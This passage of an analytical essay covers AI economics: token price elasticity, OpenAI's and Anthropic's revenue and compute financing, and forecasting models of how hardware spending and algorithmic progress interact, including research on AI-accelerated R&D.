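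Prices then fell, and in August the top 1 per cent of spenders on Ramp cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent. According to Roytburg, this group provides about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. If the price they paid per token fell by 30 per cent, roughly midway between the falls Ramp found for the two developers, they used about 29 per cent more tokens, which implies an elasticity of about 0.7. One month of data is too little to establish this. Many companies were also steering employees towards cheaper models, so the lower price was partly a result of their wish to spend less.

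Some uses of AI already need little more capability than models have. Demirer and colleagues found that people used much weaker models for translation and trivia than for programming. Translation users paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens in late 2025, compared with $1.40 for search-engine optimisation. Even at the 90th percentile, tokens came from models well below the best available. Better frontier models probably won't raise spending much on these simpler tasks, although cheaper models might lead people to translate more.

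After a capability plateau, better models would no longer add to demand, and with a price elasticity of demand near one, there would be little reason to expect efficiency gains to raise hardware spending. But according to You and Bye, revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while if progress stopped tomorrow, because many potential customers haven't yet adopted what existing models can do.

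### What the leading developers earn

OpenAI and Anthropic usually describe their sales as a run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The companies announced some of the figures below, and others come from outside sources.

| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2026 | About $24 billion | Company announcement of about $2 billion a month |
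| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | You and Bye |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over $47 billion | Company announcement |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | $65 billion | Reports cited by You and Bye |

None of these figures is audited annual revenue, and the companies count some sales differently. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and treats the cloud company's fee as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of such sales. In 2025, Anthropic's fees to cloud companies came to about 7.6 per cent of its revenue, according to Peterson, so subtracting them would lower its figure only slightly. OpenAI's revenue would be larger under Anthropic's method, but there isn't enough public information to say by how much.

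The two companies' combined revenue rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Companies with over $1 billion in revenue rarely even double it in a year (You and Bye). Growth may have slowed a little since the spring. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, but the dates and figures are too rough to be sure.

Compute takes up much of this money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is close to $40 billion a year, or about 60 per cent of its reported run rate at the end of July. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026, about $50 billion, appears to exceed its August run rate.

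### Whether compute and revenue feed one another

OpenAI argues that spending on compute helps to pay for itself. More compute leads to better models, which lead to better products and more customers, whose payments fund the next round of compute. Better algorithms would strengthen this cycle by producing a better model from each round of compute. If the cycle works as OpenAI describes, more efficient algorithms should raise hardware spending until one step no longer leads to the next.

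So far, revenue has roughly kept up with spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. OpenAI's revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's grew ninefold in 2025. But the companies also rent more compute because they have more customers to serve, so revenue and compute would rise together even if new compute did little to improve the models.

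Peterson uses the relationship to estimate how much OpenAI could earn from its planned data centres. In 2025 OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute and annualised revenue of over $20 billion. Its planned sites would bring its total to about 9.6 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At the same revenue per gigawatt, it would then earn roughly $100 billion a year. Revenue per gigawatt depends on the number of tokens a gigawatt can produce and the price of each token. If better algorithms triple the number of tokens and competition cuts the price to a quarter, revenue per gigawatt falls by 25 per cent.

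Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, doubts that the cycle can continue at its recent pace. He argues that steady gains in capability have required exponentially growing inputs, and that reinforcement learning has improved models largely by teaching them to use longer chains of reasoning well. A developer can spread the cost of a training run over all its customers, but it has to pay for a long chain of reasoning every time a model produces one. If each new generation costs ten times as much to run and its work is worth only four times as much, more customers won't make up the difference, because serving each of them costs just as much.

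Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, and therefore more inference, but replies that the cost of any fixed capability falls quickly. Gundlach and colleagues' results are consistent with both views. The price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold. For example, a task that costs $1,000 when a model can first do it might cost $100 to $200 a year later, but by then the newest models are doing harder tasks that cost more than $1,000.

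A high cost per task needn't stop people from buying AI if a human would cost more. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how long a task models could complete for less than a set fraction of what a person would charge, with limits from a quarter down to a thirty-second. If capability gains depended on unaffordable runs, they would shrink under the tighter limits. Redwood concluded that the gains haven't come from AI becoming less affordable. This weakens Ord's argument as an account of the past few years. But he expected most of the slowdown in 2027 or later, so the strong revenue growth of 2026 doesn't refute his forecast.

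Developers also need revenue to grow as fast as compute spending to keep the gap between them manageable. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and spends $12 billion on compute, and that spending triples each year. If revenue also triples each year, investors have to cover $18 billion after two years. If revenue only doubles each year, they have to cover $68 billion. The cycle could therefore fail even while customers were doubling their spending every year.

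### What fast followers take

A frontier model may not keep its advantage long enough to repay its costs. None of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had been available that February. Anthropic's average price on Ramp rose after it launched Fable 5, and OpenAI's rose after it launched Sol, but both increases faded as customers found cheaper models that were good enough.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and earns $200 million a month above its running costs until rivals catch up. If rivals take eight months, the developer makes $600 million. If they take four, it loses $200 million. Better algorithms lower the developer's initial cost, but they also let rivals catch up sooner. At MIRI's estimated rates of catch-up progress, 16- to 60-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match an existing model after about seven to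 ten months. That assumes the follower can use the best methods immediately, which many can't.

Cheap models have taken surprisingly little of the market. On OpenRouter, open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Their share of tokens rose from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, but fell back to 25 per cent by December after xAI released a popular closed coding model. Nagle and Yue also found that closed models handled 80 per cent of tokens on average, at six times the price of open models. Only 3.6 per cent of Ramp's business customers use open or Chinese models. Benchmarks may miss some advantages of closed models, and companies may value a familiar supplier, privacy or technical support.

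The leaders' revenue also suggests that being a few months ahead is still worth a lot. China's six leading AI companies, which develop many of the best open models, together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. The lag matters most in fields such as programming, where Demirer and colleagues found that users move quickly to new models. But most price competition may come from the leaders themselves. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, told Roytburg that Anthropic probably had some pricing power but that OpenAI was reducing it by charging lower prices.

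High revenue doesn't prove that frontier training is profitable. Anthropic had nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025 and operating losses of more than $8 billion, according to reports that Peterson cites. Its later results have been better, but they don't yet show how much cash will remain after it pays for the next models.

Fast followers could also hold back spending on training clusters while total spending on inference keeps growing. A customer who moves from Claude to a cheap open model still needs chips to run it, and may use more tokens at the lower price. Losing that customer mainly reduces Anthropic's incentive to train another expensive model.

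### Equity, debt and supplier deals

Developers have raised much of the money for hardware by selling shares. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Of the $65 billion, $15 billion came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies. Those that sell computing services to Anthropic can profit from its purchases as well as from its shares, so they may accept a lower return on the shares than an ordinary investor would.

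Debt is increasingly important, even for companies that have little profit to borrow against. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of borrowing for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips (TPUs). Investors led by the fund manager Apollo lend to a separate company rather than to Anthropic. That company buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the loans from the lease payments.

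| Group of lenders | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom covers losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Broadcom makes the chips with Google and profits when Anthropic uses more of them. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the chips sold, and would pay the A1 and A2 lenders whatever they were still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted when it still owed the full $34.5 billion and the chips sold for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get all of that money plus another $15 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would get nothing. The B lenders accepted this risk in return for higher interest.

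Epoch AI found a similar arrangement for the buildings. Five projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres, which they will rent to Fluidstack, which will rent them to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York, lenders still charge 7.75 per cent interest. Epoch AI thinks this rate reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

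From this case, Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near future. Lenders made much of this money available before Anthropic's revenue surged. Forkast, a trade publication, puts Anthropic-linked private borrowing at $71 billion within two months. But executives from three companies that sell computing capacity see capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck, according to The Information's summary of a panel it held. Smaller sellers may well find it harder to borrow than Anthropic, which had Google and Broadcom behind it. Google and Broadcom can't guarantee unlimited debts either, so one successful case is weak evidence that the next few hundred billion dollars will be as easy to raise.

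### Why spending could fall before revenue does

When investors pay for part of a developer's hardware, the developer's spending depends on what investors expect as well as on what customers pay now. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion in one year, raises another $40 billion and spends all $90 billion. The next year its revenue grows by 40 per cent to $70 billion, but investors had hoped for more and refuse to invest again. The developer then has to cut its spending by 22 per cent even though its revenue grew rapidly.

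Peterson calculates that, to justify their 2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need annual revenue of $2.79 trillion in ten years if investors want a 15 per cent return and the companies eventually keep a quarter of their revenue as cash. If investors accept 10 per cent and the companies keep 40 per cent, they would need $733 billion. In the first case, about three quarters of the companies' value comes from cash they would earn after the tenth year. A small change in what investors believe about the late 2030s can therefore change how much a developer can raise now, even if none of its customers leaves.

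OpenAI is especially exposed to such a change. Peterson cites a *Financial Times* report that the company expected to spend $278 billion more than it would take in from 2026 to 2030. To carry out that plan, it needs investors to stay confident for several years.

Developers also have to forecast demand when they order hardware. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in monthly growth lead to very different outcomes within one or two years, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026). Usage that grows by 10 per cent a month rises almost tenfold in two years, while usage that grows by 7 per cent a month rises fivefold. A company that orders hardware for tenfold growth and gets fivefold growth has about twice the capacity it needs. It would have good reason to stop ordering until demand caught up, despite the growth in usage.

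Contracts make existing payments harder to cut. Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure commitments over about a decade, and about 80 per cent of them either can't be cancelled or require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. But many of its large customers reportedly have no long-term contracts. If those customers spent less than expected, Anthropic would still have to pay for capacity it had already ordered, so most of the initial cut would fall on new orders. Chip makers would see orders fall well before Anthropic's total compute spending did.

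Falling token prices add to the risk because a company that borrowed to build a data centre owes the same amount each month even if its customers pay half as much per token. It can still meet the payments if its chips produce twice as many tokens and it sells them all. According to Roytburg, Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds could be vulnerable if prices don't hold up. Smaller cloud companies issued these bonds to build data centres, often before they had tenants.

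A capability plateau would be especially hard on lenders. If better algorithms then reduced the number of chips developers needed, tenants would find it harder to justify their leases, and the used chips that secure the loans would lose value. Broadcom and Google would have to cover losses just as demand for their own products weakened. If capability kept rising, the same algorithms could make old chips more valuable, since each could do more useful work, and lenders would have less reason to stop funding new ones.

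## Forecasting models and the difficulty of linking the two

Forecasts of AI progress need a figure for hardware spending, but nobody has measured how spending responds to better algorithms. Some forecasters choose the figure themselves. Others assume that spending improves algorithms but leave out any effect of better algorithms on spending. A few calculate spending from what AI adds to the economy.

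### Models that set investment by hand

Epoch AI built its Direct Approach model in 2023 to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In each simulated future, such AI becomes possible in the first year when

A × I × F > R

Here A is algorithmic efficiency relative to the starting year, I is spending on the largest training run, F is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and R is the number of FLOP the AI would need with the starting year's algorithms.

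In the model, spending starts at about $60 million and grows at a randomly drawn rate until it nears a randomly drawn limit. In 80 per cent of simulations, that limit lies between 0.0137 and 1.46 per cent of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at 2023 output. Algorithmic progress has its own growth rate and limit. With the default settings, the model gives a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050.

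The model samples algorithmic progress and spending independently, so futures with fast algorithmic progress are no more likely to have high spending than futures with slow progress. To see why this matters, suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of either 2 or 8 each year, spending grows by a factor of either 1.5 or 3, and hardware prices stay the same.

| Link between the two | Annual growth in effective compute | Years to reach 10,000 times today's level |
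|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 6, 12 or 24 times, all equally likely | 8.4, 5.1, 3.7 or 2.9 |
| Fast algorithms always come with fast spending growth | 3 or 24 times | 8.4 or 2.9 |
| Fast algorithms always come with slow spending growth | 6 or 12 times | 5.1 or 3.7 |

Typical growth is about 8.5 times a year in every row, so a forecaster who ignores the link could get the typical case right and still be badly wrong about the extremes. Epoch AI suggests that models like this one may give wider ranges than models that explain investment, and may overstate the chance of very late arrival. In the example, both happen if fast algorithmic progress holds spending back, but if it speeds spending up, the model gives too narrow a range and understates the chance of very late arrival.

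A user can also enter a faster rate of algorithmic progress and get an earlier forecast for AI's arrival. Spending stays the same only because no equation in the model makes it depend on algorithmic progress.

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of the number of large models leaves out algorithms. It has three scenarios for the cost of the largest training cluster. The growth rates in the table are based on five years of growth from $3 billion, Epoch AI's figure for the start of 2025.

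| Scenario | Cost in 2030 | Growth per year | What happens | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 1.6× | Developers finish clusters already under construction, then investment levels off | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 2.3× | Past trends continue, supported by revenue | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 3.2× | Investors become convinced that widespread automation is near | 528 |

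The median scenario is lower than its description suggests. Epoch AI describes it as a continuation of the historical trend, in which spending roughly triples each year, but five years of tripling would turn $3 billion into about $730 billion. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI cut the 2030 figure from about $300 billion to $200 billion after checking electricity supply. It also halved the figure for the aggressive scenario, but training in that scenario would still need about 700 gigawatts in 2030, when Epoch AI expected all AI to have around 100.

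In the stories behind these scenarios, AI progress does affect investment. Epoch AI gives disappointing progress as a possible reason for the conservative scenario, in which spending levels off at $30 billion. But spending could also level off there because fast algorithmic progress had brought developers to a capability plateau, so observing that leveling off wouldn't show how algorithmic progress and spending are connected.

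Epoch AI tested its method on past data and found that its forecasts of the number of large models were off by an average of 5 at two years ahead and 8.5 at five years ahead. This is encouraging for the model counts, but the test extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment, so it provides no support for the spending scenarios.

### A one-way link from compute to algorithms

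Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, let spending affect algorithms. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. Their model has two equations:

H = F(A × T)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

H is the time horizon, T is training compute, E is experimental compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. More experiments speed up discovery, and the exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better.

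Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experimental compute grows steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, where A^β grows exactly as fast as E^λ. Algorithms then grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, the time horizon grows at the rate

ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

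where ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon from one per cent more effective compute. Everything in front of g is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

"Halving" here means going from, say, two doublings a year to one. The paper estimates ε at about 0.45 and uses 0.95 for λ/β in one of its checks. With these values, fourfold annual growth in compute makes algorithms improve by a factor of 3.7 a year and the time horizon grow by a factor of 3.4, which is close to the seven-month doubling that METR measured for 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles each year, algorithms improve by a factor of 1.9 a year and the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8.

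The result holds only if ε stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same methods. A single value of ε explained about 91 per cent of the variation within families. Adjusting for how well each developer balanced model size and data raised this to 95 per cent. However, the largest models fell somewhat below the fitted line, and two families are too few to show that the relationship will hold for much larger models.

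The forecast bases future spending on OpenAI's own projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, an agent that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

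Adding human researchers to the second equation makes little difference. In a rough calculation, halving compute growth while staff numbers keep growing cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. Neither version lets AI do research, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge excludes a software-only acceleration, in which algorithms improve faster and faster without more hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* describes how one might work, with AI systems adding to the effective research workforce, which builds better AI systems, which add to the workforce again. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if experimental compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more slowly each year.

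The link also runs in only one direction, from spending to capability. If a researcher discovered a much better algorithm, the forecast time horizon would jump, but OpenAI's projected spending would stay the same. This is most awkward in a version of the forecast that allows for diminishing returns. That version lengthens the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven, and its formula implies an upper limit on the time horizon. A real developer near the limit would probably stop buying hardware for larger training runs, but in the model OpenAI's spending keeps growing on schedule.

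### Models with a closed loop

In a closed-loop model, better AI also changes how much people invest. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023) presented an early formal model of this kind. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the tasks in the economy and in research. The share of world output that goes to AI grows at a set rate, which rises once AI can do enough tasks for investors to "wake up" to its value. Output grows too, so the same share buys more hardware. Investment therefore responds to capability through a rule that Davidson chose, and the model does not calculate whether the spending would be profitable.

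*GATE* replaces the rule with an imaginary planner who divides the economy's output each year between consumption, computing hardware, research on chips and algorithms, and other capital. The planner aims to maximize the total value of present and future consumption, giving later consumption less weight. Better algorithms change the return on hardware, so the planner changes how much to buy. Building up hardware quickly costs extra, which keeps investment from jumping immediately to its best level.

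A planner who knows the future and owns the whole economy is a poor stand-in for OpenAI or Microsoft, because it never has to raise money from sceptical lenders or buy chips only to keep up with a rival. *GATE* has an optional setting in which investors are unsure how much compute is needed for automation and revise their beliefs as they see results. Its designers expect this uncertainty to lower investment. Another setting makes the planner ignore some of the wider benefits of research and so invest too little. These settings make the model more realistic, but they don't add competition between developers.

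*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) presents a more general theory of economies in which advances in one kind of research aid others and rising output funds more inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, applies this theory to AI and assumes that additions to compute rise by the same percentage as output.

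| Model | What determines investment | Do better algorithms change it? | Can capability reach a plateau? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach | Random growth rate and limit | No | Not represented |
| Epoch AI's model counts | Three scenarios | No | Only as a possible story behind low investment |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's projections | No | Only in the version with diminishing returns |
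| Davidson's 2023 framework | Rule that depends on automation and output | Yes | When AI can do every task |
| *GATE* | Planner's choice | Yes | When AI can do every task |
| Cunningham and colleagues' version of the 2026 theory | Proportional to output or a company's budget | Yes, through capability | If extra effective compute stops adding capability |

Davidson's framework and *GATE* cap capability at the point where AI can do every task. Beyond that point, larger training runs can't automate anything more, but additional chips still supply more AI workers. A plateau that might make investors give up, such as one at the level of a good chatbot, would leave most tasks to people. A *GATE* user could imitate such a plateau by setting an enormous compute requirement for full automation, but that would make the later tasks very expensive to automate rather than impossible.

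### The three terms in the economic-loop condition

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would speed up without any outside growth in researchers, compute or other inputs. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. With data held fixed to keep things simple, their condition is

a × r / d + b × t + a × b × x / d > 1

The letters stand for elasticities, and the table gives assumed values for an example. Setting both *a* and *t* to 1 means capability is measured in units of effective compute.

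| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| a | Rise in capability from better algorithms | 1 |
| t | Rise in capability from more training compute | 1 |
| r | Rise in the speed of algorithmic discovery from more capable AI | 0.2 |
| x | Rise in the speed of discovery from more research compute | 0.5 |
| d | Fall in the growth rate of algorithms as they improve and further gains get harder to find | 1 |
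| b | Rise in the budget from more capable AI | 0, 0.4 or 0.6 |

The term a × r / d measures the research loop, in which better algorithms produce a more capable AI that helps find further algorithms, without any money involved. The term b × t measures the training loop, in which a more capable AI brings in money for larger training runs. The term a × b × x / d measures the experiments loop, in which the same money pays for experiments and AI research assistants, which improve the algorithms.

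| Value of b | Research loop | Training loop | Experiments loop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The tipping point is at a *b* of about 0.53. At 0.4, each doubling of effective compute raises the budget by 32 per cent, and progress gradually slows unless something outside the model adds to it. At 0.6, the budget rises by 52 per cent per doubling and progress accelerates, so a fairly small error in estimating the budget response is enough to reverse the forecast.

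Whenever *b* is positive, more capable AI brings in more money, so a sum below one doesn't mean that better algorithms reduce spending. The threshold separates self-sustaining progress from progress that needs outside support, and spending can rise for years on either side of it.

A capability plateau would stop all three loops, because every term contains either *a* or *t*, and both fall to zero when extra effective compute adds no capability. Saturated demand would be less damaging because it would set *b* to zero but leave the research loop running.

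Even then, the model doesn't fully represent what might happen to hardware spending at a plateau. Since additions to compute are proportional to the budget, spending would level off when capability did. In the model, developers can't respond to better algorithms by buying less hardware and keeping the money, as the simple theory predicts they would at a hard ceiling.

### The calibration without economic loops

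Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower, so they left them out when they tried to put real numbers into the condition. What remains is the research loop:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The model uses a return to research of 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. It puts the effect of algorithms on capability at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle number, the effect of capability on research effort, then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, for the product of the three to exceed 1. Each extra point on the index must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

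One estimate of the actual effect is a 9 per cent productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The estimate assumes that this fourfold gain came over those 16 points, with each point raising productivity by the same percentage.

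This is a very rough calculation, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, and reasonable changes can move it a long way in either direction:

- Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 review of another Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and noted that people find it hard to give accurate answers to such surveys.
- The fourfold figure comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.
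- Faster staff don't speed up experiments by the same amount. If staff contribute a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity is worth only about 3 per cent per point.
- The gain may have come late. If all of it came in the last 8 points, each of those was worth 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.
- The threefold rate of algorithmic progress comes from older data. With Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold, and research inputs still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimated 9.

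The calibration therefore can't tell us whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. It's more useful as a list of what to measure.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence, based on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused this. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance but considered that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

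Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. These differences greatly change how fast algorithms would have to improve. Suppose effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, 4-fold from hardware and 3-fold from algorithms. If progress doubled in speed and hardware growth stayed the same, algorithms would have to improve 36-fold a year. If progress sped up by a factor of 1.4, they would have to improve about 8-fold.

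Either result would be hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which capability growth can't speed up for long unless compute growth does too. But the index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. METR's statement is also about training compute, so faster growth in experimental compute could still have contributed.

METR's assessment doesn't show that the acceleration would continue by itself, since Anthropic was also adding staff and hardware. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling is accurate, Anthropic would be above the 15 per cent threshold as long as the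 new model scored less than about five points higher. METR regards the poll answers as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

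### The missing budget parameter

METR's assessment concerns the research loop. Both economic loops depend on *b*, how much a capability gain raises a developer's budget, and nobody has a credible estimate of it. Cunningham and colleagues list it among the data they would like. They note that revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that developers finance most of their spending with outside investment.

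Revenue growth gives a naive estimate of *b*. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he covers. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, these figures would imply a *b* of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The tipping point in the earlier example was 0.53, so the economy would have crossed it in 2025.

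That conclusion would be premature, because the calculation leaves out investors' money and, like the elasticities inferred from the industry's growth, attributes all revenue growth to a single cause. Causation also runs partly from spending to capability, since larger budgets produce more capable models.

Investors' expectations make it harder to link capability to spending. Suppose investors give a developer $30 billion in January because they expect its next model to gain ten points by December. The model gains exactly that, and the budget doesn't change. Someone who compared budgets just before and after the release would conclude that capability had no effect, even though investors provided the money because they expected the gain. Researchers therefore need to know what investors expected beforehand.

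Because AI developers compete, the answer for one company can differ from the answer for the industry. If a better model lets one developer take $10 billion of sales from another, the winner's budget rises but the industry's doesn't. The loser might cut its spending, or it might borrow to catch up. If it borrows, its budget rises because a rival's model improved, and a forecaster couldn't explain the increase using data on the loser's own models.

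When supply is limited, a company may be unable to buy all the hardware it has budgeted for. A developer might want to double its hardware after a breakthrough but find that suppliers can deliver only 20 per cent more. Deliveries would then understate its response to the breakthrough, while higher chip prices could make its spending overstate that response.

The parameter also has a different value for the whole economy. One survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite asked over 5,000 executives about AI. Nine in ten said it hadn't affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years, and the executives expected it to raise output by an average of 0.8 per cent in the next three. These answers suggest that capability has very little effect on GDP, even while AI companies' revenue multiplies. A loop could therefore be strong for a single developer, which can take spending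 from other firms, but weak for the economy that eventually has to pay for the hardware.

### A minimal linked model

A model that could test both possibilities in Epoch AI's footnote needs to let investment rise or fall when algorithms improve. It could be fairly small:

1. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency times training compute, and may or may not have a ceiling.
2. Algorithms improve faster with more experimental compute, more researchers and more capable AI, but further gains get harder to find.
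3. Developers want to buy hardware until the last dollar is expected to earn only a dollar. Expected earnings depend on their own models, their rivals' models and how customers respond to prices.
4. Actual spending moves gradually towards wanted spending, and suppliers limit how fast it can rise.

A simplified example shows how the same equations can produce both outcomes. One developer rents training hardware at a constant price. The ceiling is 1,000 times the initial effective compute. Below it, the developer's desired spending grows with the square root of algorithmic efficiency, which corresponds to an *n* of about 0.67 in the earlier theory. Beyond that point, the developer wants only enough hardware to reach the ceiling. Each year, actual spending closes half the proportional gap to desired spending, so a developer that spent 100 last year and now wants to spend 173 will spend 132.

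| Year | Spending if algorithms improve 2× a year | Spending if algorithms improve 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 154 | 199 |
| 4 | 289 | 538 |
| 5 | 404 | 470 |
| 6 | 569 | 254 |
| 7 | 667 | 108 |
| 8 | 510 | 41 |

Faster algorithms raise spending for the first five years and sharply lower it afterwards. The fall is steeper than it would be in the full model because the example leaves out inference and keeps algorithms improving at the same rate after research budgets shrink.

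Each equation needs different data, much of which only developers have.

| Part of the model | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Capability | Results at several scales of training compute, using methods from different years |
| Algorithms | Yearly spending on researchers, experiments and AI research assistants, with the resulting efficiency gains |
| Expected earnings | Sales and investor forecasts made before a model's release, compared with results afterwards, for the developer and its rivals |
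| Cost of finance | Interest rates and share prices that developers are offered after a model does better or worse than expected |
| Actual purchases | Orders, cancellations, delivery dates and chip prices |

Surveys could fill some of the gaps. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Developers could similarly ask their finance departments how next year's hardware budget would change if the next model scored five points above the forecast, and how it would change if a rival's model did. The answers would be guesses, but they would address the missing parameter directly and separate the effect of a company's own progress from that of its competitors' progress.

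Researchers could test a linked model by fitting it to data up to 2024 and checking whether it predicts spending in 2025 and 2026 better than extrapolating past spending does. If it doesn't, Epoch AI's decision to set investment by hand would still be the better choice for short forecasts. Even a good result would mostly test the model's predictions for periods when capabilities are still improving, because no developer has yet had to decide what to buy at a real capability plateau.
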